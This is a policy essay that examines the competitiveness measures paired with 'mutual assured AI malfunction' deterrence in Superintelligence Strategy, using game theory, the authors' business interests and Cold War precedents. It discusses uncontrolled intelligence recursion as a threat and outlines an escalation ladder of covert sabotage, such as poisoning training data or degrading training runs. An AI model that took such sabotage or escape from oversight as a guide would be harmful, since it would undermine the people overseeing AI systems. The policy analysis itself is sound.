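# National competitiveness measures in the mutual assured AI malfunction proposal

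## What is proposed alongside AI deterrence, and why?

Mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) is a form of deterrence in which a state that tries to dominate others through AI expects its rivals to sabotage the attempt. The name comes from *Superintelligence Strategy*, a March 2025 policy paper on AI and national security by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang. The name echoes mutual assured destruction, the Cold War condition in which neither nuclear power could attack the other without being destroyed in return.

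Besides deterrence, the authors want governments to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists and to build up their own countries' strength through competitiveness measures. These measures are domestic production of AI chips, military use of AI, legal rules for AI agents (systems that take actions, such as buying or coding, on someone's behalf), immigration of AI scientists, and political stability.

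*Superintelligence Strategy* defines superintelligence as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. The paper says that AI researchers now anticipate superintelligence, but does not claim that it exists. A superintelligence bid is a state's attempt to build it first and gain lasting dominance from it.

### How MAIM would work

If one state builds superintelligence before a rival does and keeps control of it, the rival faces a strategic monopoly, in which one state has enough power to subject the others to its will. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics of the paper, give missile defences, new drones and cyberweapons as examples of what could produce this monopoly, but they put more weight on the pace of innovation. A state with the only superhuman scientists and engineers could field one breakthrough after another before anyone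 could respond, and might eventually undo nuclear deterrence itself. No government would risk its survival on a rival's promise to use superintelligence peacefully.

The rival is no safer if the owners lose control of their AI. Hendrycks and Khoja consider the most plausible route to dominance to be an intelligence recursion, meaning fully autonomous AI research in which AI systems design their successors. They expect human oversight to be minimal at this stage, so the result might be a system that no state controls, and they add that even the racing state's allies would have cause for alarm. Because the project's success and failure both threaten the rival's survival, the rival has a reason to stop it beforehand without knowing which will happen.

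Much of the argument depends on AI's recursive self-improvement being fast and decisive. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney objected that the United States and China are probably only months apart in AI, a gap that seems too small to lead to total dominance by either. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a small lead could become an enormous one if machines took over the research, and they quote Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI, who both expect AI to speed up its own development. These quotes are good evidence of what the companies are aiming at, but rather weaker evidence that a small lead will grow this way. The deterrence argument doesn't require certainty, though, only that a government think this outcome likely enough that waiting would be reckless.

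Hendrycks and colleagues arrange the means a state could use to stop a rival's AI project as an escalation ladder. Espionage is at the bottom, because a state has to know how far a project has got before it can judge whether to interfere. Covert sabotage comes next. A blackmailed insider might tamper with the training data, or hackers might subtly degrade a training run so that the finished model performs worse than expected. Open cyberattacks on data centres and their power supply are higher up, followed by physical strikes, which they include but think are probably unnecessary. They also think a state might threaten assets unrelated to AI in dire circumstances. They call sabotage, cyberattacks and physical strikes against a rival's AI project "maiming attacks".

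They expect a stalemate because a project is so hard to protect against all this. Frontier training takes billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in buildings so large and hot that, as Hendrycks and Khoja point out, they are hard to put underground. Security at most laboratories is lax. The supply chain for the best chips is fragile enough that a powerful state could block it for months or years. A government could try to fix each weakness, but that would take time and money away from the AI work. A state considering a bid for superintelligence should therefore expect to lose the project before it succeeds, and so has little reason to start. Its rivals reason the same way about their own projects. The stalemate doesn't require a treaty. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang hold that MAIM already describes the position of the AI superpowers, and Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*,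 restates their argument as a forecast that countries will forcibly prevent their rivals from racing to superintelligence.

MAIM only partly resembles nuclear deterrence. Mutual assured destruction works by retaliation, because the victim of a first strike keeps enough weapons to destroy the attacker. MAIM works by pre-emption, and Hendrycks and Khoja compare it to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. The saboteur does not have to survive an attack first, and the victim does not have to find out who was responsible.

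The penalty is also milder, though, and here the critics have a point. Iskander Rehman of the RAND research institute and his colleagues observed that a state which halts its own programme loses it, and that a maiming attack would do little more harm than that, so the state may as well try. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the racing state would suffer more than the loss of its programme, because it would have to spend heavily on hardening its data centres and its refusal to negotiate would prove its intentions to everyone else. They doubt that any state would press on regardless in the face of such a response. They also hold that MAIM is worth having even if it fails to prevent superintelligence, because it slows the racer down and steers it towards less risky methods. That may well be right, but it is a more modest claim than a stalemate, since a determined racer would still continue.

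A deterrent threat also needs a defined trigger. Hendrycks and Khoja propose the recursion, when a huge fleet of AIs in a rival state engineers the next generation on its own. They think disruption would then clearly be justified. Another critic, David Abecassis, doubts that states would have time to disrupt a recursion, since it might finish in days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections give months to years, and that if the recursion proves too late a trigger, states can agree on earlier ones with the help of inspections and continuing talks. They expect the arrangement to be temporary, holding off a destabilising race for some years until states can move to limits that each side can verify.

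### Three parts and the threats they answer

Sabotage deals with only some of the dangers that Hendrycks and colleagues see in AI. They match threats to responses in a table, and the version below includes only the entries most relevant here.

| Part of the strategy | Threat | Main instruments |
|---|---|---|
| Deterrence | Superweapons; loss of control over an intelligence recursion | The prospect of maiming attacks |
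| Nonproliferation | Rogue actors who obtain AI that can hack infrastructure or help to make pathogens | Security for chips, for information and for the AI systems themselves |
| Competitiveness | Shifting economic power | Domestic chips, military AI, rules for AI agents, immigration, political stability |

Economic power shifts as AI takes over more of an economy's work, because a country's wealth comes to depend on its compute, the processing power available for training and running AI. Compute in turn depends mainly on the number and quality of the country's AI chips. A country short of compute could fall behind without anyone attacking it. The threat of sabotage does little to prevent this, because sabotage is a response to a rival's bid for total power, not to its faster economic growth.

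The authors pair deterrence with competitiveness measures because deterrence secures only a state's survival, and a country safe from a strategic monopoly could still decline. *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, a shorter statement of the same strategy in TIME, argues openly from American interests. It says the West has a decisive advantage in AI chips that Chinese competition could disrupt, so the United States should step up design and manufacturing at home. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, in its *Statement on the Center for AI Safety's Superintelligence Strategy paper*, likewise said the competitiveness part is meant to keep the United States a leader in the technology.

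### The competitiveness measures

Three of the measures concern what a state manufactures, deploys and legislates, and they partly overlap with the US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025.

- Chip manufacturing: Hendrycks and colleagues want advanced AI chips made on American soil, because the present supply depends heavily on Taiwan, which China claims as its territory.
- Military AI: armed forces should adopt AI, drones included, so that a lead in the laboratory becomes strength in the field.
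- Rules for AI agents: the law should settle what an agent owes to the person it acts for and to everyone else, so that businesses and their customers can rely on it.

The fourth proposed measure is to make it easier for AI scientists to immigrate, because their skills are scarce and chips and data centres are of little use without them. Recruiting a scientist from China also reduces China's pool of talent, whereas building a chip plant in the United States takes nothing away from China. Researchers with professional ties abroad make it harder for any state to run a secret project, which supports MAIM because deterrence depends on rivals being able to see what the other side is doing. However, a laboratory that recruits openly has to work harder to protect its models and methods from theft, and that protection is a large part of its role in nonproliferation.

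The proposal includes political stability because AI may strain governments from within. Part of the remedy is to use AI systems to forecast how likely events are, which could help leaders see where a policy or crisis is heading before they commit themselves. Of all the measures, this is perhaps the most likely to make a rival safer too, since a government that reads a crisis correctly is less likely to strike an AI project that poses no threat. However, human and AI forecasters do best on questions with a long record behind them, and there are no past bids for superintelligence to learn from.

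Finally, Hendrycks and colleagues want the gains from automation shared widely. If AI displaces large numbers of workers while the income goes to the owners of chips and models, those who lose out may well turn against the political order that allowed it. A rival has little reason to fear how another country shares income. But this measure assumes the rapid economic use of AI that the other measures promote, since there must first be gains to share.

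### The authors and their interests

According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49*, at the time of publication Hendrycks was the centre's director, Schmidt was a former chief executive of Google, and Wang was chief executive of Scale AI, which prepares data for training AI models. Hendrycks, who founded the centre, was still its director in September 2025. He was then also editor-in-chief of *AI Frontiers*, which the centre funds and which published his reply to the critics.

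Schmidt was involved with military AI before the paper. He led the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which published its final report in 2021. In January 2024, Gizmodo relayed a Forbes report that he was building a company called White Stork to make attack drones for Ukraine. The business has since gone by several names. In 2025, Ukraine signed an agreement for hundreds of thousands of AI-controlled drones with Swift Beat, a company The Decoder described as headed by Schmidt. UNITED24 Media found that Swift Beat's owner is an Estonian company whose sole beneficiary is Schmidt. Both outlets reported that Ukraine would get the drones at cost. Delo.ua's *Бывший гендиректор Google инвестировал около $400 млн в Украину и miltech*, a summary of a Forbes Ukraine investigation, reports that several of his defence ventures merged in 2025 under the name Perennial Autonomy, and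 that he and other partners put more than $10 million into D3, a fund for defence start-ups.

Perennial now also sells to the American military. In June 2026 the company announced a three-year contract for AI-driven counter-drone systems, according to UAS Magazine's *Perennial Autonomy awarded $500 million IDIQ contract to deliver counter-drone systems*. The contract leaves quantities open, so the $500 million is best read as a ceiling, not money already spent. Military Times' *Neros, Perennial Autonomy lead in Pentagon’s drone competition* (2026) reported a further order for 8,000 drones after Perennial placed first for long-range attacks. The paper urges governments to acquire drones, among other things, so this commercial interest bears directly on one of its recommendations.

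Three months after the paper came out, Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49 percent of Scale AI, according to Exame's *Como um jovem de 28 anos conquistou Zuckerberg* (2026), and Wang left Scale to lead Meta Superintelligence Labs, which develops Meta's most advanced models. He kept a seat on the board of Scale, whose customers have included governments. He has continued to warn about the technology, writing in November 2026 that superintelligence was arriving and that he found it hard to imagine humanity keeping control of "fully unconstrained recursive self-improvement", as reported in Anews' *Meta AI chief says superintelligence is coming* (2026). The paper singles out a similar process as a ground for sabotage. A rival government would judge for itself whether a private laboratory's research amounts to a state's bid for dominance.

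The competitiveness measures raise the same problem of judgement. Under MAIM, a state's AI projects are safe only while its rivals do not take them for a superintelligence bid, so Hendrycks and Khoja advise against hardening AI development in ways that others could see as a drastic escalation. Yet the competitiveness measures would have that same state make more chips, arm itself with AI and recruit the best scientists it can find. An appendix to the paper includes the metric "Improve relative power over other states", and relative power, unlike wealth, cannot rise for everyone at once. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang believe that states can compete in these fields instead of over superintelligence. Some of the measures may well be compatible with deterrence while others feed the race it is meant to restrain, since Beijing would view a chip factory differently from a scientist's visa.

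## Can rivalry be steered into chips, drones and growth instead of superintelligence?

Hendrycks and colleagues do not expect the United States and China to stop competing. They hope that the two will compete in fields where one can be ahead without threatening the other's survival. Their reasoning runs through several parts of the paper, and it is easier to judge in order:

1. Great powers will go on seeking advantage over one another, and AI is now one of the main ways to get it.
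2. They can seek it by producing chips, manufacturing drones and growing their economies with AI. All of these make a state stronger without giving it a strategic monopoly.
3. The threat of maiming attacks makes a superintelligence bid a bad investment, so an ambitious government does better to put its resources into the fields in step 2.
4. As AI makes states richer, their leaders have more to gain from dealing with each other, and relations improve. States can then attempt an intelligence recursion slowly and under joint supervision.

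The final step shows that *Superintelligence Strategy* proposes to postpone superintelligence rather than abandon it. A joint recursion would presumably begin with a negotiation over who runs it and who benefits, and the state with the most chips would have the most bargaining power. So even a government that fully followed the paper's advice would have some reason to want chips for superintelligence.

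Step 3 depends on deterrence, and the prisoner's dilemma shows how much deterrence has to achieve. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) uses this game to set out a view it rejects, that a state should race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as proficient as the most competent humans in every cognitive field. Each of two states gets 3 points if neither races and 2 points if both do. A state that races alone gets 4 and leaves the other with 0. The numbers only rank the outcomes, but racing is the better choice whatever the rival does: 4 beats 3 if the rival holds back, and 2 beats 0 if it races. Both states therefore race, and both end up worse off than if neither had.

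Sabotage can change two of the game's payoffs. If a state racing alone expects to lose its project, its payoff drops from 4 to below the 3 it would get from mutual restraint, so it has no reason to race while its rival holds back. But a state that expects its rival to race still prefers racing (2) to holding back (0). It will hold back only if its ability to sabotage the rival protects it enough to raise that 0 above 2. Chips, drones and growth make restraint more attractive by giving states something to gain while they leave superintelligence alone. They may also make a later race more attractive, if the gains can fund one.

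The argument therefore depends on four conditions. The permitted contests must satisfy most of states' desire for advantage. States must be able to pursue them with resources that are not equally useful in a bid for superintelligence. Rivals must be able to distinguish growth from such a bid, and the state that is losing must accept its position.

### Would winning these contests be enough?

The best support for the proposal on this point comes from a footnote in which Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum explain what they count as a race. They say a race has a goal state at which somebody has won, and remark that "there is no GDP race". If advanced AI does not allow its owner to dominate everyone else, other countries can live with losing, because they may catch up in time. A country that makes fewer chips this year can make more next year, but it might not get another chance if it comes second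 to superintelligence. Hendrycks and Khoja similarly call many ordinary gaps in military capability "costly but bearable", unlike a rival's sole access to superintelligence. But they are defending sabotage in that essay, and do not argue there that a contest in chips or drones would draw states away from superintelligence.

Some observers think China already values the more ordinary contests for their own sake. Mazarr's RAND essay, *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, relies on reports that Chinese experts see the competition as gradual and put as much weight on applying and spreading AI as on having the most capable model. These experts also expect China's open-source models, though less powerful, to win it influence abroad. A state with these views might well accept the bargain in step 2.

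American analysts have urged their own government to think in the same way. RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* proposes an "AI diffusion marathon" instead of a sprint to AGI. Just Security's *Rethinking the Global AI Race* (2025) argues that comparisons with the Manhattan Project point the country towards the wrong goal, because AI has no clear endpoint. But these are recommendations, and people tend to recommend what a government isn't already doing. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission advised Congress to set up a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI.

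Mazarr summarises the competitiveness part of the strategy as "ensuring that others don't get to superintelligence first". This is probably a misreading, since the threat of sabotage applies to American projects too. But if an analyst who had studied the paper closely enough to criticise it read it this way, the distinction between competing in AI industries and competing for superintelligence must be hard to keep in mind.

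A more serious difficulty is that economic growth may itself give one country a decisive lead. According to *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 AI forecast *Situational Awareness*, robots could fully automate labour and growth could plausibly reach tens of percent a year. Within a decade at most, the leading economies would far outgrow the rest, and their robot factories would give them the capacity to dominate. If two economies start at equal size and grow at 5 percent and 2 percent a year, the faster one is a third larger after ten years, which the slower one can tolerate. If the rates are 30 percent and 3 percent, the faster one is about ten times as large and could perhaps impose its will on its rival without ever trying to build superintelligence.

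No large economy has grown at 30 percent a year for a decade, so the forecast is speculative. But Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang can't simply dismiss it, because their own case for deterrence assumes that AI could speed up technical progress enormously. If AI could do that for weapons, it is not obvious why it wouldn't also speed up economic growth.

*Superintelligence Strategy* says in its discussion of economic power that AI chips may come to define how powerful a nation is, but its discussion of deterrence says that "superpowers will not accept a large disadvantage in AI capabilities". A state that falls far behind in chips will be short of compute, and so will end up with the kind of disadvantage it is supposed not to accept. Drones raise the same difficulty on a smaller scale. The paper recommends that states manufacture them, but it also lists next-generation drones among the superweapons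 that advanced AI might produce.

Read charitably, the paper does not contradict itself. The national emergency it describes is a rival with vastly more powerful AI, and the drones on its list are presumably designed by superhuman engineers, unlike the drones that factories make today. Hendrycks and Khoja narrow the danger further, to one state having sole access to superintelligence. The paper still leaves a wide range of cases undecided, such as a state with five times its rival's compute and distinctly better AI. That lead is larger than an ordinary gap but well short of a monopoly, and the redirection argument works only if rivals would tolerate leads of this size.

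### Do the same resources feed both contests?

The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American defence research group, describes AI as a general-purpose capability and the rivalry over it as "industrial-base competition over inputs" such as compute, chip factories and talent. The institute opposes arms control for AI, arguing that negotiators cannot count and cap a general-purpose capability as they would a class of weapons. Its analysis is just as much a problem for Hendrycks and colleagues, because if ordinary AI competition and a superintelligence bid depend on the same inputs, a state that wins the first contest is better placed for the second.

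Some items on the proposal's list are easier than others to separate from the pursuit of superintelligence. Drones are the easiest, because airframes, motors and batteries are no use in training a model. Advanced AI chips are the hardest, because a data centre that runs AI agents for businesses can use many of the same chips for training, and a large stock of them may shorten the path to a bid for superintelligence. Whether economic growth can be kept separate depends on what people do with the money.

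Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang treat growth and superintelligence as substitutes, meaning that a state pursuing more of one pursues less of the other. They could instead be complements, where more of one brings more of the other. For example, a state might spend 100 units a year on AI, with 60 going to deployment (putting existing AI to work in businesses and the armed forces) and 40 to frontier research (building more capable AI). If the state follows Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang's advice and changes the split to 80 and 20, and its budget is fixed, research halves and stays at 20 permanently. In that case the two activities are substitutes, and redirection works as they hope.

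Suppose businesses pay for the AI they use, so that every 2 units spent on deployment add 1 unit to each later year's budget. The table shows spending on frontier research, with the last column showing a state that ignored the advice and kept research at 40 percent.

| Year | Fixed budget, 20% to research | Growing budget, 20% to research | Growing budget, 40% to research |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 20 | 40 |
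| 2 | 20 | 28 | 52 |
| 3 | 20 | 39 | 68 |
| 4 | 20 | 55 | 88 |
| 5 | 20 | 77 | 114 |
| 11 | 20 | 579 | 551 |

By year 4, the state that turned to deployment is spending 55 units on research, more than the 40 it spent before it changed course. In year 11 it overtakes the state that never changed course. Research spending equals the budget multiplied by research's share of it, so a state that halves that share still spends more on research than before once its budget has more than doubled.

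The example is crude because it ignores that better models earn more, which would favour the state that kept up its research, and assumes that returns on deployment never fall as the market fills up. With lower returns, the crossover would come later or not at all. Even so, the example suggests that redirection may delay work on superintelligence and then fund a larger effort. The delay has some value, since MAIM is only meant to hold until states can agree on verifiable limits. But if those limits come late, the states will have more money for a race than they had at the start.

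The fixed budget in the first column looks unrealistic, since Mazarr describes the pace of AI investment in both the United States and China as "breakneck". How much of the new money reaches frontier research depends on who earns it. A drone company will mostly spend its revenue on more drones. A chipmaker will probably put its profits into new factories, which helps frontier laboratories indirectly by giving them more and better chips. But many of the firms that sell AI models to businesses also do frontier research themselves. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most frontier AI companies are planning for an intelligence recursion, so some of the revenue from ordinary economic competition goes to the companies most interested in starting one. A company that builds a data centre for its customers can also use it later to train a model.

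*Superintelligence Strategy* has a reasonable answer to the concern that economic competition will fund the race to superintelligence. Companies put revenue into frontier research because they expect it to pay, and it will stop paying if the threat of sabotage is strong enough. A company that expects to lose a billion-dollar training run will spend the money on something else. On this view, deterrence turns chips, drones and growth back into substitutes for superintelligence rather than complements to it.

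That answer relies heavily on deterrence, which the competitiveness measures may weaken. AI projects are easy to sabotage partly because data centres are costly to defend and the chip supply chain is fragile. A state whose AI revenue is growing quickly can better afford the defences, and a government that moves chipmaking home is trying to make the supply chain harder to block. Both changes would make the state safer from coercion in general, which is a good reason to want them, but they would also make step 3 of the argument less reliable.

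### Can a rival tell growth from a bid?

In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a RAND commentary published in the same month as the paper, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) doubted that anyone could know when a rival's AI had become dangerous. Each side would have to study the other's AI development "with an intensity verging on paranoia", misperception would be likely, and the result could be a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". In his later essay, Mazarr adds that there is no obvious threshold at which to attack. He also thinks the threat is not credible, because neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. If he is right, competing to build data centres makes the threat even less credible, because it adds targets.

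Hendrycks and Khoja concede that poor visibility could lead a state to strike too early. They deny that this problem is specific to MAIM, because states racing for superintelligence would have the same fears and the same bad information with or without the theory. The talks and inspections they propose could at least reduce the uncertainty. This seems a fair defence of deterrence, but it is a less convincing defence of the competitiveness measures, because those measures call for more chips and more AI work of every kind, and a state looking for signs of a recursion would have to search through all of it. According to AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), reliable observation is already harder than MAIM's proponents admit.

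Hendrycks and Khoja also deny that a threat needs a precise boundary. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They have not said how destructive it would have to be, and no rival has taken down the American power grid. But both sides would recognise an attack on a power grid when it happened. If a company hands over a little more of its research to AI each month, its rivals have no comparable event to recognise. A vague threat can deter a state from a clear act like the cyberattack, but it is less obvious that it can deter a state from gradually moving into something that its own leaders may not regard as a bid for superintelligence.

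Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's definition of racing makes this problem worse. They count a state as racing if its main purpose in developing frontier AI is to go faster and reach AGI before others do. Two states could therefore buy the same chips and hire the same engineers while only one of them was racing. Satellite images can show how many data centres a country has, but not what its leaders want them for. It follows from the definition that a racing state avoids rules that would slow its own frontier AI and tries to slow its competitors', and outsiders might observe these two priorities. But a government that lightened regulation to help its businesses, and restricted chip exports to keep chips away from terrorists, would seem to have both priorities without trying to reach AGI first.

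The redirection argument depends on a visible boundary between ordinary growth and a bid for superintelligence, and on states being able to tolerate second place. Each of two accounts of how superintelligence would arrive makes one of these conditions harder to meet. Mazarr expects it to arrive in many small steps, more slowly than many predict and unevenly across fields. Biology and strategic decision-making may be too complex for even very intelligent AI to master quickly, and many discoveries will need years of testing and manufacturing before they give anyone an advantage. A state could then tolerate losing ground for a while, since no single moment would bring dominance, but there would also be no single point at which ordinary growth became a bid. The intelligence recursion that Hendrycks and Khoja expect would be a much clearer boundary, but it would also make a small lead far more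 frightening to whoever is behind.

### Will the losing side accept its position?

According to the National Institute for Public Policy, China understands that it is behind in foundation models (the large general-purpose systems underlying AI products) and in the hardware for advanced AI, so it gains if everyone else slows down while it speeds up. The institute offers this as a reason to distrust Chinese proposals for arms control. Other states that are behind can have the same incentive, and MAIM gives them a justification for acting on it. A state that is losing the chip contest has a motive to describe the leader's new data centres as the start of a superintelligence bid, and it might sincerely believe the description. Hendrycks and Khoja defend sabotage as an effort to preserve "some balance of power", but a rival's economic growth can upset that balance just as a secret laboratory can.

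Perhaps neither side has to lose overall. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, China is far behind in chip production and working hard to catch up, but it is the country most likely to dominate in applications of AI because it already outdoes America in most advanced manufacturing and in building infrastructure. Some observers call China's plan "fast follow". If the article is right, America could lead in chips while China leads in factories and perhaps in drones, and each government would have a success to show its public. This is the most promising version of the redirection argument, but it requires both governments to value the two kinds of success about equally. A government that believes chips define national power will not think that leading in applications makes up for a shortage of chips.

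Other countries have less to gain from redirecting the rivalry. Delaney points out that Russia, which cannot otherwise compete in AI, may have more reason than China to resort to sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that a state with a weak AI programme might even prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their best models. Redirection offers such a state little. If the superpowers competed over chips and growth, Russia would still fall behind, only more slowly, and it does not need a large AI industry to attack another country's.

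Falling behind in a technology was less threatening to a superpower in the Cold War, because it could still retaliate with nuclear weapons. To restore some of that security, Mazarr proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to pre-empt each other's AI progress, that the United States keep investing enough to avoid falling decisively behind, and above all that it make its infrastructure and AI systems harder to attack. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy*, also put resilience first. They want the United States to be able to come through the race to advanced AI safely whatever course it takes, rather than to win it or slow it down.

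A state that feels secure in this way has less reason to sabotage a rival that is pulling ahead, so resilience may help the losing side more than drone factories would. But resilience is hard to combine with MAIM, because Mazarr's version includes hiding, dispersing and hardening AI facilities, the kind of step that Hendrycks and Khoja advise against. If these measures worked, they would also protect a superintelligence project from sabotage, and the threat of sabotage gives states a reason to settle for chips, drones and growth.

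## How did technological competition and nuclear deterrence coexist in the Cold War?

The idea that rivals can compete in some fields while deterrence closes off others comes from the Cold War. Hendrycks and colleagues say their strategy echoes the American combination of deterrence, nonproliferation and containment. Containment was the policy of resisting the spread of Soviet power without going to war to overthrow it. In their version, competition replaces containment and "channels great-power rivalry into increasing power and resilience". They expect MAIM to postpone superintelligence "much as mutual assured destruction once restrained the nuclear arms race".

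The United States and the Soviet Union competed for four decades without a nuclear war. Much of that competition, in fields such as education, computing and conventional weapons, had little effect on either side's ability to retaliate. But both governments, especially the American one, also spent heavily on ways to find and destroy the other's nuclear forces, and continued long after each could destroy the other. The Cold War is a favourable precedent for the competitiveness measures only if they resemble the competition that left retaliation largely unaffected more than the efforts to target nuclear forces.

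### Assured destruction and the ABM Treaty

The standard American account of nuclear deterrence comes from Robert McNamara, defence secretary from 1961 to 1968. His *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson* defined assured destruction as the "clear and unmistakable ability" to destroy Soviet or Chinese society even after a surprise attack. At one point he put the requirement at a fifth to a quarter of the Soviet population and half of Soviet industry. He distinguished this from damage limiting, the ability to reduce the harm an enemy can do by shooting down its missiles or destroying them before launch. Assured destruction depends on the force that survives the first strike, so a state can have far fewer weapons than its rival and still deter it.

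This gave Washington a reason to eventually stop building. According to *The Great Society and the Politics of Assured Destruction, 1963–1966*, Lyndon Johnson and McNamara needed to limit military spending to protect their domestic programmes, and they reasoned that the Soviet Union would not seek parity because it could already destroy America in retaliation. They were wrong, and by the early 1970s the Soviet Union had more intercontinental missiles than the United States.

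Missile defences threatened mutual deterrence. Suppose a state needs 200 warheads to reach their targets, and its rival builds a defence that stops half of those fired. The state can restore its deterrent by ensuring that 400 warheads would survive an attack instead of 200. The rival would then face the same destruction as before, despite its expensive defence. A defence is more alarming when combined with a first strike, because a system that would fail against a full attack might stop the few missiles that survived the strike.

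In a later memorandum to Johnson, McNamara applied this reasoning to both sides. The United States had spent about $4 billion on missile defence research since 1955, and another $1.2 billion over five or six years on devices to help its missiles get through Soviet defences. He was confident that the United States could counter whatever Moscow built, and he expected Moscow to respond to an American defence by enlarging its missile force. He made the argument public in a speech on what he called the nuclear "action-reaction phenomenon", which appears in the U.S. Department of Defense's *McNamara Announces ABM Deployment* (1967). In the same speech he announced a limited defence, which he justified mainly by China's much smaller force.

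The Joint Chiefs of Staff had pressed for a larger system. According to a State Department history, one of their favourite arguments was that the Soviet Union already seemed to have one, known as Tallinn. American intelligence could not at first tell whether Tallinn was meant to stop aircraft, missiles or both, and the Chiefs cited this uncertainty as evidence of hostile intent. Later information showed that Tallinn was weak and posed no major threat to American retaliation.

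The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit missile defences in the 1972 *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* (ABM Treaty). Its preamble describes such limits as "a substantial factor in curbing the race in strategic offensive arms". Each side could defend two areas, which a later protocol reduced to one. The treaty ended on 13 June 2002, after the United States withdrew, as NTI records.

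Hendrycks and colleagues treat the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty as a model for MAIM. They want states to agree not to fortify their data centres, so that AI projects stay as open to sabotage as cities were to missiles. But the treaty protected mutual vulnerability only by limiting defences. An interim agreement signed the same day froze the number of missile launchers, and neither document limited how many warheads a missile could carry or how accurate they could be.

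### Competition that left mutual vulnerability alone

Containment is older than the nuclear stalemate. George Kennan, the diplomat who gave the policy its name in 1947, expected the Soviet system to weaken from within if the West resisted it patiently. NSC-68, a government paper that Paul Nitze and his staff drafted in 1950 after the first Soviet atomic test, called for a much faster build-up of military and economic strength. Harry Truman hesitated over the cost until the Korean War broke out, and military spending then roughly tripled. Much of the money went to conventional forces, but NSC-68 also recommended more nuclear weapons, so it is an awkward model for a policy meant to separate ordinary competition from a bid for dominance.

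The American response to Sputnik, the satellite the Soviet Union launched in October 1957, fits the proposal better. Within a year the United States had founded NASA and the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, later DARPA), and Congress had voted money for student loans and for teaching science, mathematics and foreign languages. None of this reduced the Soviet Union's ability to retaliate. Space technology was never purely peaceful, since Sputnik's rocket was an intercontinental missile, but it also produced the reconnaissance satellites that each side later used to check the other's compliance with the ABM Treaty.

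Washington and its allies also tried to slow Soviet technology down. From 1949 to 1994 they coordinated export controls through CoCom, a committee that relied on its members' agreement rather than a treaty. Its best-known failure came in the 1980s, when Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway supplied the Soviet Union with machine tools that could shape quieter submarine propellers. The tools' effect is disputable because Soviet submarines were already becoming quieter. But quieter submarines are harder to find, so any help the tools gave would have made Soviet retaliation more certain. Controls on factory equipment could therefore affect the nuclear balance.

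Andrew Marshall, a RAND analyst who later ran the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment for four decades, developed a method for this sort of rivalry. His report, declassified in 2010, is available in German as RAND's *Langfristiger Wettbewerb mit den Sowjets* (1972). It starts from the premise that the United States was in a prolonged arms race and should work out what the contest consisted of, decide what it wanted from it, and become an effective competitor. In practice this meant looking for fields where American strengths met Soviet weaknesses. For example, the Soviet armed forces had spent heavily on air defence since the German invasion, so an American bomber could be worth building partly to make Moscow spend money on stopping it. Shishko (1979), in *Long-term military competition, past, present, and future*, compared the Department of Defense to a firm with a competitor, which has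 to decide what to produce as well as how to produce it cheaply.

Marshall's method does not distinguish between building ordinary military strength and threatening the other side's deterrent. A programme to hunt missile submarines could satisfy it as well as a better fighter aircraft could.

The offset strategy of the late 1970s was mostly a safer kind of technological competition. Harold Brown, Jimmy Carter's defence secretary, and William Perry, who ran the Pentagon's research, wanted to make up for the Soviet bloc's larger armies in Europe with sensors, guided weapons and stealth aircraft. These were meant to hit tanks and airfields, and the better they worked, the less NATO would have to rely on nuclear weapons early in a war. The Gulf War of 1991 showed how effective they had become. But improvements in electronics and guidance were also useful in nuclear missiles.

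In 1987, fourteen American companies formed Sematech, a consortium to improve chip manufacturing methods, and the government contributed about $100 million a year through DARPA. American firms regained market share in the early 1990s, although economists disagree about how much of the credit Sematech deserves. Sematech is only a partial precedent for a policy of domestic chip production, because its main competitor was Japan, an American ally that had no reason to fear a military threat from better American factories. The government therefore never had to consider how a nuclear rival would interpret the subsidy.

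The government was also unusually involved in Sematech. In *In the Shadow of the Garrison State* (2000), the political scientist Aaron Friedberg argues that four decades of military rivalry did not give the United States a centrally directed economy because Americans distrusted state power. That distrust, reinforced by Congress and business, defeated most proposals for high taxes, comprehensive planning and control over where factories were built. The government bought weapons and research from private companies and universities instead of directing industry as a whole. Friedberg thinks this restraint helped the United States outlast the Soviet Union by keeping the economy productive.

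His account supports using subsidies and contracts rather than state control in AI. But it also suggests that a government that lets companies decide what to do with their technology can encourage them to build chips and sell AI to businesses, but has few ways to keep them out of superintelligence research. The same freedom carried much less risk in the Cold War because the government was the only lawful American customer for a nuclear missile.

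### Competition that attacked mutual vulnerability

In 1970 the United States deployed its first intercontinental missile with several warheads that could hit separate targets (MIRVs). One purpose was to overwhelm Soviet defences, which would have made retaliation more reliable. But MIRVs also made striking first more attractive. If every missile has one warhead, an attacker has to use at least one missile for each one it destroys, whereas a missile with three warheads can destroy several.

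Accuracy mattered at least as much as explosive power. Analysts estimate the chance that a warhead destroys a missile silo as 1 − 0.5^((R/C)²), where R is the greatest distance at which the explosion can destroy the silo and C is the distance from the target within which half of all warheads land. When R and C are equal, the chance is 50 percent. Halving C raises it to about 94 percent, but doubling the explosive power raises it only to about 67 percent, because R grows with the cube root of the power.

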